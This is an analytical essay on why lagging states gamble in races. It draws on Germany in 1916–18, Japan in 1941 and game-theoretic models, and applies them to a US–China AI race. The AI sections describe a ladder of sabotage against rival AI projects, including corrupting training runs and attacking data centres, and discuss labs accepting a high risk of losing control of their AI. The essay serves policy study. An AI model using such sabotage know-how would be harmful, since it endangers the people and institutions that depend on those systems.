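On 18 December 1916 the American president, Woodrow Wilson, asked both sides to state their peace terms. David Lloyd George, the new British prime minister, replied the next day. He demanded full restitution and reparations, and guarantees against future aggression, and blamed the war on "the Prussian military caste". Germany's rulers would have had to give up power to accept these terms, and British leaders knew they would refuse. On 28 December the cabinet also learned that Germany would probably resume unrestricted submarine warfare in March or later.

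Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. Germany had tried it in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times after protests from neutral states, especially the United States. A new campaign might starve Britain of supplies and force it to negotiate, but it would also probably bring the United States into the war, which would make a German defeat much worse.

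The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence. By late December he had no alternative to offer, and Hans Peter Hanssen, a member of parliament, wrote in his diary that the chancellor would soon lose his post unless he gave way. Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign secretary, said he would reject the campaign if someone could "show me a way to obtain a reasonable peace".

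The military commanders met on 8 January 1917 to agree their position. Hindenburg said in his summary, "We count upon war with America". When Bethmann asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked in return what position he expected to be in by autumn if Germany had not used its submarines. The emperor and his advisers approved the campaign on 9 January, and it began on 1 February. The United States declared war in April. German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping that month, but Britain began sailing merchant ships in convoys and did not ask for peace.

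Goemans and Fey consider two other explanations. One is that Germany wanted to signal its resolve, but it had already launched such campaigns twice, so Britain would have learned little from another. The other is that German leaders expected their enemies to break any peace agreement and wanted extra territory as protection. This fits poorly with the leaders' willingness to restore Belgium, on certain conditions, in exchange for the return of German colonies, which would have helped the economy but done little for Germany's defence.

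There is strong evidence that Germany's rulers tied the peace terms to their own survival, but weaker evidence about how likely they thought the submarine campaign was to succeed. In a memorandum of December 1916, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff predicted that the campaign would force Britain to seek peace within five months. Anyone who believed him could have supported it simply because it seemed likely to work. Goemans and Fey point out that Ludendorff did not expect to bring Britain to its knees, and hoped only to sink enough shipping for a "sensible peace". But he could still have thought that the campaign improved Germany's prospects on average.

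There is also some doubt about whose interests the gamble served. If Germany was heading for exhaustion and defeat, a German with no privileges to protect might have made the same choice. Gambling for resurrection requires the rulers' interests to diverge from the country's. The best evidence that they did is the elite's attitude to reform. Goemans and Fey cite the historian Hans Gatzke, who judged that most of those who benefited from the regime feared losing their privileges at least as much as military defeat.

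Germany gambled again in 1918. *Gambling on War* describes how a failing economy and the American declaration of war left Germany needing a quick success, and how its commanders hoped to win on the Western Front before American troops arrived. Their spring offensive gained ground but did not end the war, and in November the emperor abdicated as revolution spread through Germany. However, mixed regimes were not the only ones to persist. The Allies had also kept launching costly offensives without significant gains, and both sides remained convinced that carrying on was worth the risk. The 1918 offensive also made some military sense under any German government, because delay would only have brought more Americans.

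### Evidence from many leaders

Goemans and Fey acknowledge that one case cannot replace a test on many wars. Such tests exist, but their results are mixed.

*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) models how much a leader will concede to avoid fighting. Leaders in the model concede less when their hold on office depends heavily on the outcome of a dispute, and when losing office has harsh consequences. The model correctly predicted which types of non-democratic regime were more involved in wars. This supports the claim that leaders' personal fates affect their foreign policy, but it is weaker evidence that leaders gamble, since a leader who refuses to make concessions may not be choosing a riskier military strategy.

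An earlier study, Chiozza and Goemans's *Peace Through Insecurity* (2003), found that leaders with a higher risk of losing office were less likely to start international crises. If insecurity alone made leaders gamble, we would expect them to be more likely to start crises.

Chiozza and Goemans returned to the problem in a 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, and separated leaders by how they might lose power. Leaders at risk of removal through regular procedures, such as elections, were less likely to start conflicts, and those at risk of a coup or revolt were more likely to. The difference makes sense because how leaders lose office strongly affects what happens to them afterwards, as Goemans found in *Which Way Out?* (2008). A prime minister who loses an election can usually go home, while a ruler who falls in a coup often faces prison, exile or death.

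Even the result for coups does not clearly show gambling for resurrection. A ruler who fears the army may start a conflict to keep officers busy far from the capital, which could help the ruler even without a victory. Researchers also cannot observe a leader's risk of removal directly, so they have to estimate it from the circumstances. Most of these findings concern who starts conflicts, while Downs and Rocke were explaining why leaders continue a war they are losing. On balance, the statistics support the narrower claim that leaders take more risks abroad when they fear violent removal, but not when they fear losing an election.

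### What leaders would lose in an AI race

This research is about war, so applying it to AI is an inference. The theory would predict reckless behaviour from a state that is behind in AI if its leaders expected to lose power for coming second and had an option with a small chance of keeping them in office.

Most leaders probably would not lose power just for trailing in a technology. The Soviet Union lost the race to put people on the Moon in 1969, and Leonid Brezhnev stayed in power until his death in 1982. His government had kept its crewed landing programme secret, so it could pretend it had never been racing. The effects of falling behind in AI, such as slower growth or weaker armed forces, might take years to appear, and citizens would have trouble connecting them to any one decision.

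The public may not be able to see that their country is falling behind in AI. Citizens in Downs and Rocke's model know little about whether a war was wise, but they can see that it is going badly. In AI, respectable measures from the same year put the gap between the United States and China anywhere from almost nothing to nine months. A government that controls the press can publicise the measure that makes it look best, and a government that can hide a defeat has less reason to gamble to avoid it. Hiding the loss is harder from generals and senior officials, who may have better information and may be the people most able to remove a leader. The government also could not hide it from the public if the leading state used AI to inflict an obvious humiliation, for example by disabling a weapons system during a crisis.

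Under this theory, an autocrat who is secure at home should be among the leaders least likely to gamble. He can stay in office if his state remains second, while a failed attack on the leading state might end in war or a coup. An insecure autocrat who expects rivals to use any setback to justify a coup has much less to lose. Xi Jinping's security in office therefore matters as much to this argument as China's position in AI. Prospect theory would predict that even a secure ruler might gamble if he were determined to catch up.

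The leading state can influence which of these situations a laggard's ruler is in. Germany's rulers in 1916 believed that a moderate defeat would destroy them, and Britain's terms gave them no reason to think otherwise. If the leading state threatens to use its AI advantage to bring down the laggard's government, second place will look as bad to that government as total defeat. A credible promise to leave the government alone, and perhaps to share some of the benefits of advanced AI, would give its leaders something to protect. But a state on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage would find it hard to make that promise credible.

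The theory does not predict that leaders keep getting more reckless as the AI gap widens. In an example using Goemans and Fey's formula with 200 supporters, a leader can choose a gamble that yields a support probability of either 0.6 or 0, with the same average as the cautious policy.

| Support probability under the cautious policy | Chance of survival with caution | Chance of survival with the gamble |
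|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92% | No gamble needed |
| 0.4 | 8% | 61% |
| 0.2 | Almost 0% | 31% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | 15% |

The gamble adds 53 percentage points to the chance of staying in office for a leader who is somewhat short of safety, but only 15 for one who is far short. If a failed gamble also put the leader in personal danger, such as a high chance of death in a war, the leader who is far short might decline it. Similarly, a leader facing retirement has no selfish reason to risk an AI catastrophe that would also kill the leader, but may accept risks that fall mainly on other people.

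The people who run AI programmes may be more tempted to gamble than heads of state. A minister who has promised to catch up by a certain date could lose the job for any failure, and so could the director of a national laboratory. The closest match to the insolvent bank is a private AI company that is about to run out of money. If it releases a powerful model without proper testing, its owners keep the profits if the model succeeds. If the model causes great damage, they lose a company that was going to fail anyway, and the public suffers most of the harm. This could happen in the leading state as easily as in the laggard. The gamble would be to cut corners on safety, since a company director can skip tests without a head of state's permission.

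## The argument that a lagging state acts before the gap becomes permanent

Prospect theory attributes a lagging state's recklessness to how its leaders perceive losses, and gambling for resurrection attributes it to leaders whose interests differ from the country's. In theories of preventive action, by contrast, a government can judge the odds correctly, have no taste for risk and care only about the national interest, and still choose war because it expects to be much weaker later.

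### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

A state faces a window of vulnerability when it is, or is about to become, weak relative to a rival, and it has a window of opportunity while it is temporarily strong. The two often occur together, since a state that will be weak in two years is relatively strong today. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that war is more likely when relative power is about to shift sharply, because the state that expects to weaken has a reason to fight first.

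In a 1987 article on declining powers, Jack Levy distinguished preventive attacks from pre-emptive ones. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its rival is about to attack, and preventively when no such attack is imminent. Levy treated prevention as one motive among several, so a state can have a strong preventive motive and still stay at peace.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that when there are several great powers, only one that is much stronger than each of the others would dare to start a major war, since the rest could combine against it. When there are only two, a declining state might attack even if it is no stronger than its rival, because it faces one opponent. A contest between the United States and China looks more like the two-power case. But most research on preventive war concerns states that are ahead and fear losing their lead. A state that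 is behind in AI would instead be acting to protect its strength in other areas, such as its nuclear deterrent.

### Why the two states cannot strike a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should always be able to divide what they are fighting over in a way that leaves both better off than war would. In 1995 James Fearon asked why states fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

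Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, explain why a declining state would attack. The rising state is still weak, so it wants to avoid a war now and must compensate its rival for giving up a favourable one. If it cannot hand over enough now, it has to promise the rest for later. Once it is strong, however, it will have no reason to keep that promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that several other explanations of war, including the advantage of striking first, depend on the same problem.

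In an AI race, the leader is the rising state. It could promise never to use superintelligence against the laggard, but the laggard could not enforce that promise once the leader had it.

A small model shows when such promises fail. Count everything that the two states are contesting, now and in the future, as 1. The other quantities are:

- p1, the laggard's chance of winning a war now
- p2, its chance of winning a war later
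- c, the cost of war to the laggard
- d, the weight it puts on the future, which leaves a weight of 1 − d for the present

Fighting now is worth p1 − c. If the laggard keeps the peace, the most the leader can give it today is everything at stake in the present period, which is worth 1 − d. Later, the leader needs to offer only what the laggard could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c, or nothing if war would not pay. The laggard therefore fights if:

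- p1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p2 − c)

The table uses p1 = 0.5 and d = 0.9.

| Chance of winning later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | War |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.415 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | Peace |

The laggard in the first row is risk-neutral and knows the odds exactly. It fights because no payment the leader can make today would cover what the laggard stands to lose later. In the second row the laggard also expects to weaken, but by so little that a generous payment covers the loss. In the third row it expects the same collapse as in the first, but the cost of war is far higher, as it would be if the leader retaliated with nuclear weapons. With these numbers, the laggard no longer gains by fighting once the cost of war reaches 0.4.

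Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that the commitment problem explains how wars begin but not how they end. They count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended short of total military victory. If two states can make peace while one is still set to grow stronger, the expected growth cannot have been enough to cause the war. In their model, a large and rapid shift of power is necessary for war but not sufficient.

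A similar objection applies to an attack on an AI programme. Destroying a data centre would not remove the leader's engineers or its chip suppliers, so the leader could rebuild. The attack would have to delay the leader long enough for the laggard to catch up or for the two sides to reach an agreement. Otherwise the laggard would face the same choice again a year or two later, against an angrier opponent.

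### How often states act

Leaders have to act on the shifts in power they expect, which may differ from those that happen. In a 2015 statistical study, Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson therefore estimated how much power states could expect to gain or lose. They found that larger expected shifts made war more likely.

But many windows of opportunity close without a war. Richard Ned Lebow concluded in a 1984 article that states often do not act on them. At the time, some American strategists feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a first strike, but the Soviet Union never attempted one. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear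 programme in the early 1960s. The United States held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Bell and Johnson's result is compatible with Lebow's. War is rare, so an expected decline can make it several times more likely and still leave it unlikely.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is a good case for comparing the theories, because Japanese leaders debated the decision for months and left records of what they said. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) points out that they chose to fight a country that had ten times their industrial strength and whose homeland they could not reach.

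Japan had invaded China in 1937 and could not finish the war. It imported about 90 percent of its oil, most of it from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. He meant to keep some oil flowing and to use export licences to restrict the supply further when he chose. But officials in the State and Treasury departments wanted a harder policy and refused every Japanese application. When Roosevelt discovered in August that all shipments had stopped, he did not restore them.

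Japan had stockpiled enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought a major campaign. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the national planning board, told a conference before the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. Two months later Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said that oil for military use would last two years at most, and feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" if it waited.

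The naval balance was also about to shift against Japan. In 1940 Congress had approved a 70 percent increase in the American fleet. Japanese planners calculated that their navy, which had 70 percent of American tonnage in late 1941, would have 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

The United States would restore trade if Japan left China and Indochina and abandoned its alliance with Germany and Italy. Japanese leaders feared that further demands would follow, for Manchuria and perhaps Korea. This was a commitment problem, because Japan would still have depended on American oil after giving in, and nothing would have stopped the United States from changing its terms.

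Few of these leaders expected Japan to win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had told the previous prime minister that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence in a second or third year. In a paper for the September conference, the military wrote that an American surrender was almost impossible to expect. Japan planned to seize the resources of Southeast Asia, fortify the Pacific islands and make the fighting so bloody that the American public would accept a settlement. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said that Japan faced "national ruin whether it decides to fight the United States or submit", and he thought it should fight.

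Scott Sagan, in a 1988 article that Record quotes, rejected the common view that the decision was irrational. He found "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Record broadly agrees but gives more weight to pride. He also describes a widespread belief in Tokyo that Americans were too soft and divided for a long war, which made the plan look better than it was. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. The United States built 8,812 naval vessels during the war, compared with Japan's 589.

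Each of the three theories can claim this decision:

- **Preventive action.** Oil stocks and naval strength were both falling, so Japan's chances were better in 1941 than they would be in any later year. Record concludes that the embargo drove Japan into the logic of preventive war.
- **Prospect theory.** Japan's leaders counted their conquests as things they already owned. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the emperor at the conferences, said that giving in would throw away the gains of wars going back to the 1890s. A long shot looked better to them than a certain loss.
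- **Gambling for resurrection.** Serving officers held six of the eight main seats at the meetings that decided policy, and the army had already lost 180,000 men in China. Withdrawal would have discredited the institution they led. It might also have been dangerous for them personally, since extremist officers had murdered several senior politicians in the 1930s.

Preventive action best explains the timing of Japan's attack. Tojo, Suzuki and Nagano argued from dates, stocks and ratios, and the attack came while the fleet was near its greatest relative strength. The theory explains less well why Japan preferred war to concessions. In the model, a state with a poor chance of winning fights only if peace would leave it with almost nothing. Losing the empire would have hurt Japan badly, but the country could have survived without it, and it grew rich after 1945 with no colonies. To explain why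 its leaders treated that loss as ruin, we need to look at their reference point, their own interests or their pride.

The embargo also gave Japan less time. American shipbuilding would have weakened Japan's position over several years, whereas the loss of oil threatened to do so within months. Dean Acheson, one of the officials who blocked the licences, believed that no rational Japanese leader could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. He may have been right about the odds, but he overlooked how bad the alternative seemed to Japan's leaders.

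### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply preventive reasoning to an American project to build superintelligence. They ask what else would follow from the assumptions of people who want such a project, without arguing that it would succeed. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the state that builds it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

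If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would understand the project as well as the United States does. Since a decisive advantage would cancel their nuclear deterrents, they would see the project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, because afterwards would be too late. A full-scale nuclear exchange would be as bad for them as losing the race. But they might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and expect the war to stay limited, because the United States would also want to avoid escalation.

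Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would carry little risk of a great-power war only if rivals did not recognise the importance of superintelligence, if the United States could keep its project secret, or if rivals believed they could win. They rule out the first condition because it contradicts the assumptions behind the race, and consider the second nearly impossible for a project of the necessary size. The third requires a close contest, in which the United States could not be sure of victory.

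This third exception depends on the size of the AI gap, because a laggard has less reason to attack if it thinks it can still win, and it loses that belief as the gap widens. On these assumptions, a commanding lead makes war more likely than a narrow one does. But a close race encourages corner-cutting, so Katzke and Futerman recommend a verified agreement that neither side will build superintelligence.

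Their argument assumes that superintelligence would be decisive, and they accept that this would require a very rapid leap in military power. If it improved weapons gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep up, and there would be no last chance to act.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect something similar but think it could keep the peace. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, rivals will preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. That state could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Other superpowers can't tolerate either outcome, so they will act before they know which one to expect.

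They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage against AI developers' communications, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

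Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long. Hackers and insiders could reach a project anywhere. A government that understands this should expect to lose its project before completion, so it has less reason to start. To keep the threat from starting an accidental war, they recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear to each other, place large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services.

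Sabotage fits the model above better than war does, because it costs less. Suppose a laggard has a 30 percent chance of stopping the leader now and expects to have none later. If attacking costs 0.25, it is worth 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that the best credible peace is worth, so the laggard waits. If attacking costs 0.05, it is worth 0.25, so the laggard acts. A laggard unwilling to fight a war could therefore still be willing to sabotage the leader. But in this calculation a successful attack settles the contest, whereas most sabotage would only delay the outcome.

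The lagging state could also take risks with its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of it. For comparison, they cite the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set in the 1940s for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

### The RAND criticisms and a reply

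In March 2025, three researchers at the RAND Corporation responded with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that threats of sabotage would bring stability. Mazarr later summarised their main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argued that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for starting one. In his view, each side would watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia, and a misreading could set off an attack.

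The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it. If the loss is the same, the state might as well keep going and hope to finish first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposals. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack early even without an agreed escalation ladder. They also propose a threshold, the point at which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They add that vague threats can work, since nobody has taken down the US power grid even though the United States has never specified which cyberattack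 on it would bring a nuclear response.

The comparison with the power grid is inconclusive because everyone can see when a grid has failed, while a company could hand its research over to AI systems without any outward sign. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* likewise contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the attack itself is a clear red line. The RAND point about credibility applies more to bombing than to hacking. A lagging state would not need to hit hundreds of sites to spoil one training run, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax.

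In the later essay, Mazarr questions whether there will be a window. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years between a discovery and its military use. Neither side would then gain complete dominance at a single moment, so neither would face a last chance to stop the other. He concedes that leaders who believed otherwise might still act. He recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own harder to disable, for example by dispersing data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict through resilience.

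Stronger defences lower the laggard's chance of success, which removes one reason to attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance. They add that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its best models. Espionage and theft may therefore give a laggard an alternative to war. This is speculative, and the leader has other good reasons to protect its models, but better security could make preventive war more likely while reducing other dangers.

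The main disagreement is about how fast AI will improve once it can do its own research. If fully automated research produced superintelligence within months, the lagging state could face a real deadline, and Mazarr's gradual transition would not happen. If the gains took years to reach armies and economies, neither side would have much reason to strike first.

### Whether the leader can promise restraint

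In the model, the laggard attacks because it cannot trust the leader's promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could make such promises believable. The worst outcome that rivals fear, which the paper calls "trampling", is that the United States uses a decisive advantage to end another country's existence as an independent state. Patell and Guest argue that a rival that believed it faced this threat, rightly or wrongly, might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

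They identify two obstacles. The first is that a promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A government can normally make its word credible by staking its reputation or money, but a state with overwhelming power might not care about either. Voters might even approve if their leaders broke a promise to a foreign adversary. The second is that governments change. Even if rivals trusted the current president, they could not know who would control superintelligence later, or how that much power would affect the people in charge.

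Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the situation a laggard is likely to face in practice. The laggard might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it for trampling. Each doubt makes waiting more attractive, so a partly convincing promise might be enough to prevent an attack. The promise also only needs to last until the laggard expects to catch up or find another source of strength. They note that writers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND study at the low end.

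The leader's own statements can undermine such promises. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". This sounds much like trampling to a government that remembers 1991 as the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Speed and permanence

In the model, a laggard has a reason to attack when it expects its chance of winning to fall. A wide gap alone is not enough, because a laggard whose chance stays the same loses nothing by waiting and never fights, whether that chance is 0.5 or 0.1.

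The speed of the fall makes a large difference. When the laggard's chance drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in one step, it goes to war. If the same drop came in eight steps of 0.05, the leader could keep the peace at every step, because each loss would be small enough to offset with an immediate concession. But the concessions would be large. In the first period, the leader would have to give up 85 percent of what was at stake in that period, and it might refuse if it expected to dominate soon.

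A laggard has less reason to fight if the gap is temporary. Suppose its chance of winning falls to 0.1 but returns to 0.5 one period later. If nobody attacks it in the meantime, waiting is worth at least 0.424, slightly more than the 0.4 it would get by fighting. An article in Lawfare argues that leads in AI will be temporary because the technology is easy to copy. If so, the laggard would have less reason to fight, but the leader might attack before its lead disappeared. In the example, the leader's chance of winning is 0.9 while the laggard is weak and only 0.5 afterwards.

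A lag of four to nine months that has held fairly steady for years therefore gives China little motive for preventive action. The same lag would be much more dangerous if Beijing expected it to become unbridgeable within a year, for instance because an American laboratory was about to fully automate its research. Cutting off the chips and models that Chinese developers rely on could have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one than the oil embargo had on Japan. A navy uses up its oil, but a data centre can keep running the chips it already has, so a ban on sales slows a country's progress without forcing it to a halt by a particular date.

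The motive for war can also disappear if the laggard falls far enough behind. With the numbers used here, the laggard gains nothing by going to war once its chance of winning today is 0.2 or less, whatever it expects to happen next.

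## The argument that only a laggard close enough to win takes risks

A laggard with too small a chance of winning gains nothing from a preventive attack. Some models of technology races apply similar reasoning to cutting corners on safety. In these models, a state slightly behind may rush out an unsafe technology because it could still win, while a state far behind holds back because haste would endanger it without giving it much chance of victory. If this is right, a leader can make its rival more careful by pulling far enough ahead.

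### A race to deploy a dangerous technology

The most detailed version of the argument is a working paper listed by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, describe two states competing to be the first to deploy a powerful technology that could harm them both, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. Each period has three steps:

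1. Each state decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait. If it deploys, it can use the most capable version it knows how to build or, from level 2 upwards, a weaker version that it understands better.
2. A deployment wins the race, causes a disaster or fails harmlessly. More capable versions are more likely to win, but a state working at the limit of its knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster.
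3. If the race is not over, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and a new period begins.

A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win with no risk of disaster. This gives both states a reason to wait, but if one waits, its rival may get there first.

The winner scores 0, the loser scores −e, and both score −1 if there is a disaster. The number e stands for enmity, meaning how bad it is for one state if the other wins. It lies between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Stafford and colleagues would not expect Britain to sacrifice safety to catch up, but they think Russia might.

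They find that a gap is more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, and safer if enmity is low or the laggard is weak. A laggard at level 1 can deploy only at the limit of its knowledge. Catching up makes a hostile laggard safer because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. These results describe the least dangerous stable outcome for each set of parameter values, and real states could do worse.

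### A simplified version with numbers

Suppose that waiting means certain defeat, and that the laggard is considering one hasty attempt. Call the chance that this attempt ends the race p, which includes both victory and disaster, and call the chance of disaster d. If the attempt fails harmlessly, the laggard loses anyway. It does better by gambling than by waiting if:

- e × p > d

The table uses disaster risks from an example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which gives 0.11 for a state at the limit of its knowledge and 0.01 for one that deploys a version one step below that limit.

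| Laggard's position | Chance that its attempt ends the race (p) | High enmity (e = 0.9) | Lower enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has caught up | Same performance, more safely | Deploys the safer version, disaster risk 0.01 | Deploys the safer version, disaster risk 0.01 |
| Close behind | 0.14 | 0.126, so it gambles, disaster risk 0.11 | 0.084, so it waits |
| Far behind | 0.12 | 0.108, so it waits | 0.072, so it waits |

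The close laggard in the high-enmity column has only a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. It gambles because a disaster is only slightly worse than the defeat it expects. When a wider gap cuts its chance of winning to 1 percent, the gamble is no longer worthwhile. With high enmity, then, as a leader pulls away from an equal, its rival becomes more reckless at first and more careful later. With lower enmity, the laggard waits at both distances.

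In the full model, a laggard that waits might still catch up, so its expected loss from waiting is less than e. Suppose the close laggard has a 30 percent chance of drawing level, whether or not it first makes a failed attempt, and that a tie is worth −0.5. Its expected loss from waiting is then 0.78 instead of 0.9. Multiplying 0.78 by 0.14 gives 0.109, just under the disaster risk, so it waits. A policy that removes the laggard's chance of catching up but leaves it able to make a hasty attempt could therefore make it more reckless.

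A leader that expects the laggard to risk a disaster may deploy a riskier version of its own AI to end the race first.

Safety research can backfire too. Suppose it cuts the distant laggard's disaster risk from 0.11 to 0.08 and leaves its chance of winning at 0.01. The laggard's attempt now has a 0.09 chance of ending the race, and 0.9 × 0.09 is 0.081, just above the new disaster risk. The laggard therefore makes the attempt instead of waiting, which raises the risk of disaster from its side from zero to 8 percent. Larger safety improvements reduce the total risk, and Stafford and colleagues find that a smaller improvement is enough when enmity is high, because hostile states are already taking the risk.

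In the main model, the laggard is always exactly one level behind, and the performance of its technology is a separate parameter. The conclusion that recklessness falls as the gap widens therefore assumes that a wider gap makes a hasty attempt less likely to succeed. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which even level 3 is unsafe, which let them compare a gap of one level with a gap of two. When enmity was high and the less advanced technology worked well, the larger gap was the most dangerous.

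The prediction for AI therefore depends on whether a laggard's best technology still works against a much stronger rival. A state two years behind might still disable a power grid with an AI cyberweapon, but it would have little chance of building superintelligence first. Being far behind should discourage a state from gambling on a race to superintelligence much more than from gambling on a cyberattack.

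### Taking risks when behind in research

Economists have studied a similar choice between research strategies with steady and erratic results. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard the risky one, as a losing sports team might. Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, find that patient competitors play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. They also give a condition under which both take risks when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. They published this work in 2007 as *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*

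These findings and the claim that distant laggards are cautious can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. In an invented example, a competitor's final position is its current position plus a random change drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The change has a standard deviation of 5 points under a cautious strategy and 20 under a risky one. The competitor wins if it finishes ahead.

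| Current position | Chance of winning with caution | Chance of winning with risk | Change from taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points ahead | 98% | 69% | −29 points |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 points behind | 2% | 31% | +29 points |
| 30 points behind | Almost 0% | 7% | +7 points |

A risky strategy improves a laggard's chance of winning however far behind it is, so a laggard with nothing else to lose will always choose it. The improvement is largest when the laggard is about 9 points behind and shrinks beyond that. Distant laggards become cautious only if failure can leave them worse off than losing. A gain of 29 percentage points in the chance of winning may then justify the risk of disaster when a gain of 7 would not.

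In most of this research, a firm that fails loses only its own time and money. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, argues that a laggard has reason to choose a different and less promising research path, since it is unlikely to overtake the leader by following the same one. An AI laboratory that bets on an unproven design is doing something similar, and it is reckless only if the bet also raises the chance of disaster.

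In the *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* model, the leader invests more, but the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. Some laggards drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that even a tiny head start can drive rivals out of a patent race if they cannot leapfrog the leader. A laggard's chance of winning therefore depends on whether leapfrogging is possible as well as on how far behind it is.

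### When states learn how far apart they are

Stafford and colleagues assume that both states know their positions in the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither side's. Each state decides how much performance to give up for safety. The better performer is more likely to win, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster.

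When each state knows only its own capability, weaker states take more risks because they cannot tell whether their rival is far ahead or just as weak. When both capabilities are public, states compete less if they are far apart in capability but drop their precautions if they are close. Making capabilities public makes the race safer on balance, unless even a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory.

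For an extremely decisive race with public capabilities, the model gives simple formulas:

- leader's safety = gap / e, up to a maximum of 1
- laggard's safety = (1 − e) × leader's safety

A safety level of 1 means no chance of disaster, and a gap of 1 equals the performance a state would gain by dropping all its precautions. With e at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1 for the leader and 0.01 for the laggard. A gap of 0.9 raises those levels to 1 and 0.1. Both states take the most risk when they are level and grow steadily more careful as the gap widens.

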